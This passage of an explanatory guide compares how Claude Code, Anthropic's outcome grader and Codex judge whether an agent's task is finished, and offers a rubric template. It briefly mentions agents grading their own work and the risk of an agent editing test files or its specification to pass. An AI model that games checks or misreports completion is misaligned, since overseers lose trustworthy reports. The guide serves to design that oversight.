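The grader also seems to have accepted an outdated figure. The rubric required the company's *most recent* report, but the accepted figure was for 2024 and the run took place in May 2026. An American company whose financial year ends in December should have filed its 2025 accounts by the end of March. "The annual report for 2025" would have been easier to check than "most recent".

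Nadia's rewrite gives the agent and the reviewer the same text:

> Write a memo of no more than 1,000 words on whether we should offer same-day delivery in London from September 2027. Send it to Hana by 5 p.m. on Friday 9 April, London time. She will answer yes or no to each question:
>
> 1. Does the first paragraph recommend offering it, not offering it or waiting, and give the main reason?
> 2. Does the memo give a price per parcel from at least two couriers, each from a quote or price list dated 2027?
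> 3. Does every figure have a link to a page or file that shows the same figure?
> 4. Does the memo cite and respond to at least one source that argues against its recommendation?
> 5. Could Hana decide without asking for more facts?
>
> The memo is finished if all five answers are yes. Hana will explain each "no" in one sentence, and you may revise the memo once. If the second draft fails, Nadia will decide what to do. Comments on style don't affect the verdict. If you can't find a fact, list where you looked.

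A model could answer most of the first four questions before Hana reads anything. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader tends to approve everything unless the rubric requires it to produce evidence. A grader told to "check that the memo covers prices" would pass the memo after skimming it, whereas the third question makes the grader open every link.

The fifth question is a matter of opinion, but Nadia keeps it because a memo could satisfy the other four and still be useless. Hana's opinion is the one that counts because she is the finance manager and has to make the decision.

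If Nadia has an old memo she liked, she can ask a model what made it good and turn the answer into questions. Nowicki and Bhat recommend this over starting from a blank page. Companies already use rubrics for matters of taste. For example, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the writing tool Spiral scores drafts against its publisher's editorial principles and returns only those that pass.

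### Finishing conditions in current agent tools

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users attach a finishing condition to a task, but they differ on who applies it.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types "/goal" followed by a condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, separate model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition holds. This evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what already appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends that the condition include a check, such as a test command and its expected result. The user can also add a Stop hook, which runs a script whenever the agent finishes a turn, for a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

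The service in Nowicki and Bhat's tutorial is for developers who build their own agents and was in beta in November 2026. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* requires a description of the work and a rubric. The grader doesn't have access to the agent's conversation, so the agent's reasoning can't influence the grade. If the description and the rubric contradict each other, the result is "failed", which is similar to Metaculus's "Annulled" resolution.

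OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises Codex users to state what to achieve, what not to change, how to check progress and when to stop. Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has met the stopping condition. Based on the April 2026 code, patleeman (2026) reports in *Codex /goal Implementation* that the working model marks its own goal complete. Vaughan (2026), in *The Autonomous Execution Convergence*, likewise classes this as a self-check with no independence. OpenAI's pages date from mid-2026, but Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to goals between 29 October and 18 November.

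| Part of the specification | Claude Code goal | Anthropic outcome | Codex goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and limits | A condition of up to 4,000 characters | A description and a rubric | A goal of up to 4,000 characters |
| Evidence | What appears in the conversation | The finished work, which the grader inspects | Tests and commands that the agent runs |
| Time limit | A number of turns or a time, written into the condition | Three rounds by default, 20 at most | A stopping condition, written into the goal |
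| Verdicts | Met, not yet met, impossible | Satisfied, needs revision, failed, out of rounds, interrupted | Complete |
| Judge | A separate small model | A separate grader | The working agent |
| Amendment | A new goal replaces the old one | The user interrupts and sets a new outcome | The user edits the goal |

None of the three has a separate verdict for missing evidence. If the monitor's data never arrived, Claude Code's evaluator would probably keep returning "not yet met" and the agent would keep working, so the condition needs a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns". But a run that uses up its 20 turns also satisfies the condition as written, so "met" may not mean that the work succeeded.

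Nadia's checkout text doesn't fit into a single goal either, because the evidence arrives more than a week after the agent finishes its change. She can split it. The goal covers what the agent can show during the session:

> The change is in Owen's review queue. The output of the full test suite shows no failures, and a comparison with the original code shows no change to the test files. If these conditions are not all met after 40 turns, stop and list what is missing.

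A second task, scheduled for 22 March, can then send Ines the list of changes, since both companies' tools can start work at a set time. Ines still gives the verdict on the load time.

### A reusable template

Other tools use similar forms. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has an optional "completion contract" with fields for the outcome, how to verify it, constraints, the files and systems in scope, and when to stop and ask. xairouter's *Codex Goals Guide* summarises an OpenAI article that adds a sixth item, how the agent should choose its next step after each round. These forms cover the agent's work well, but they have no separate place for a fallback source, a named judge or amendments, all of which caused trouble in prediction markets.

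This template includes them:

> Aim: [why you want this]
>
> Done means: [one end state, with its units and threshold]
>
> Evidence: [source]. If it is missing or wrong, use [fallback].
>
> Dates: the result must be true by [date, time and time zone], and the evidence must be available by [date].
>
> Must not change: [list]. Ask me before [anything hard to undo].
>
> Verdicts: "met", "not met", "can't tell" or "cannot be done". After "can't tell", [next step]. For "cannot be done", name the obstacle and attach evidence.
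>
> Judge: [name] decides by [date]. If they are away, [name] decides.
>
> Version: [number], dated [date]. Only [name] can change this specification.

The "Done means" part of the template holds only one end state, so two unrelated jobs should get two templates. OpenAI advises Codex users to name one objective and one stopping condition. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), found that good results depend on choosing the right number of outcomes per run.

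The agent and the judge should both receive the full text. FutureSearch warns forecasters against paraphrasing a market's rules, because a summary drops the edge cases that decide close calls. If the text is too long for Codex, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* suggests putting the details in a file and referring to that file in the goal. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file.

### How much a small task needs

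Most tasks need only a line or two of this. If Nadia wants a smaller logo on the checkout page, she can write "Shrink the logo file to under 50 kilobytes and show me the page before and after." If she dislikes the result, she can restore the old file in a minute, and filling in the whole template would take longer than that.

| Task | Parts of the template to fill in |
|---|---|
| Quick and easy to undo | Done means, evidence |
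| Hours of work, or awkward to undo | Also dates, what must not change, and "cannot be done" |
| Costly or irreversible, or several people rely on the verdict | All of it |

Tessl describes a similar scale for coding work, with "micro", "normal" and "major" tasks. A micro task has one narrow, checkable outcome, and the agent can usually just record the check in its final message.

Extra detail can also make a grader worse. In a summary of research on coding agents, Vaughan (2026) describes a model that turned each task into a checklist and used it to grade several attempts. Over four versions of its instructions, its accuracy in picking the best attempt rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth, over-specified version did worse.

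A small task can still have high stakes. "Delete the accounts of customers who haven't ordered since 2020" might take an agent a few seconds, but a mistake could be permanent. In an example about getting a refund, OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* leaves consent, approval and any irreversible action to the user. Nadia can do the same by adding "Show me the list and wait for my approval before you delete anything." Until she approves the list, a mistake can only waste the time she spends reading it, so she can leave most of the template blank.
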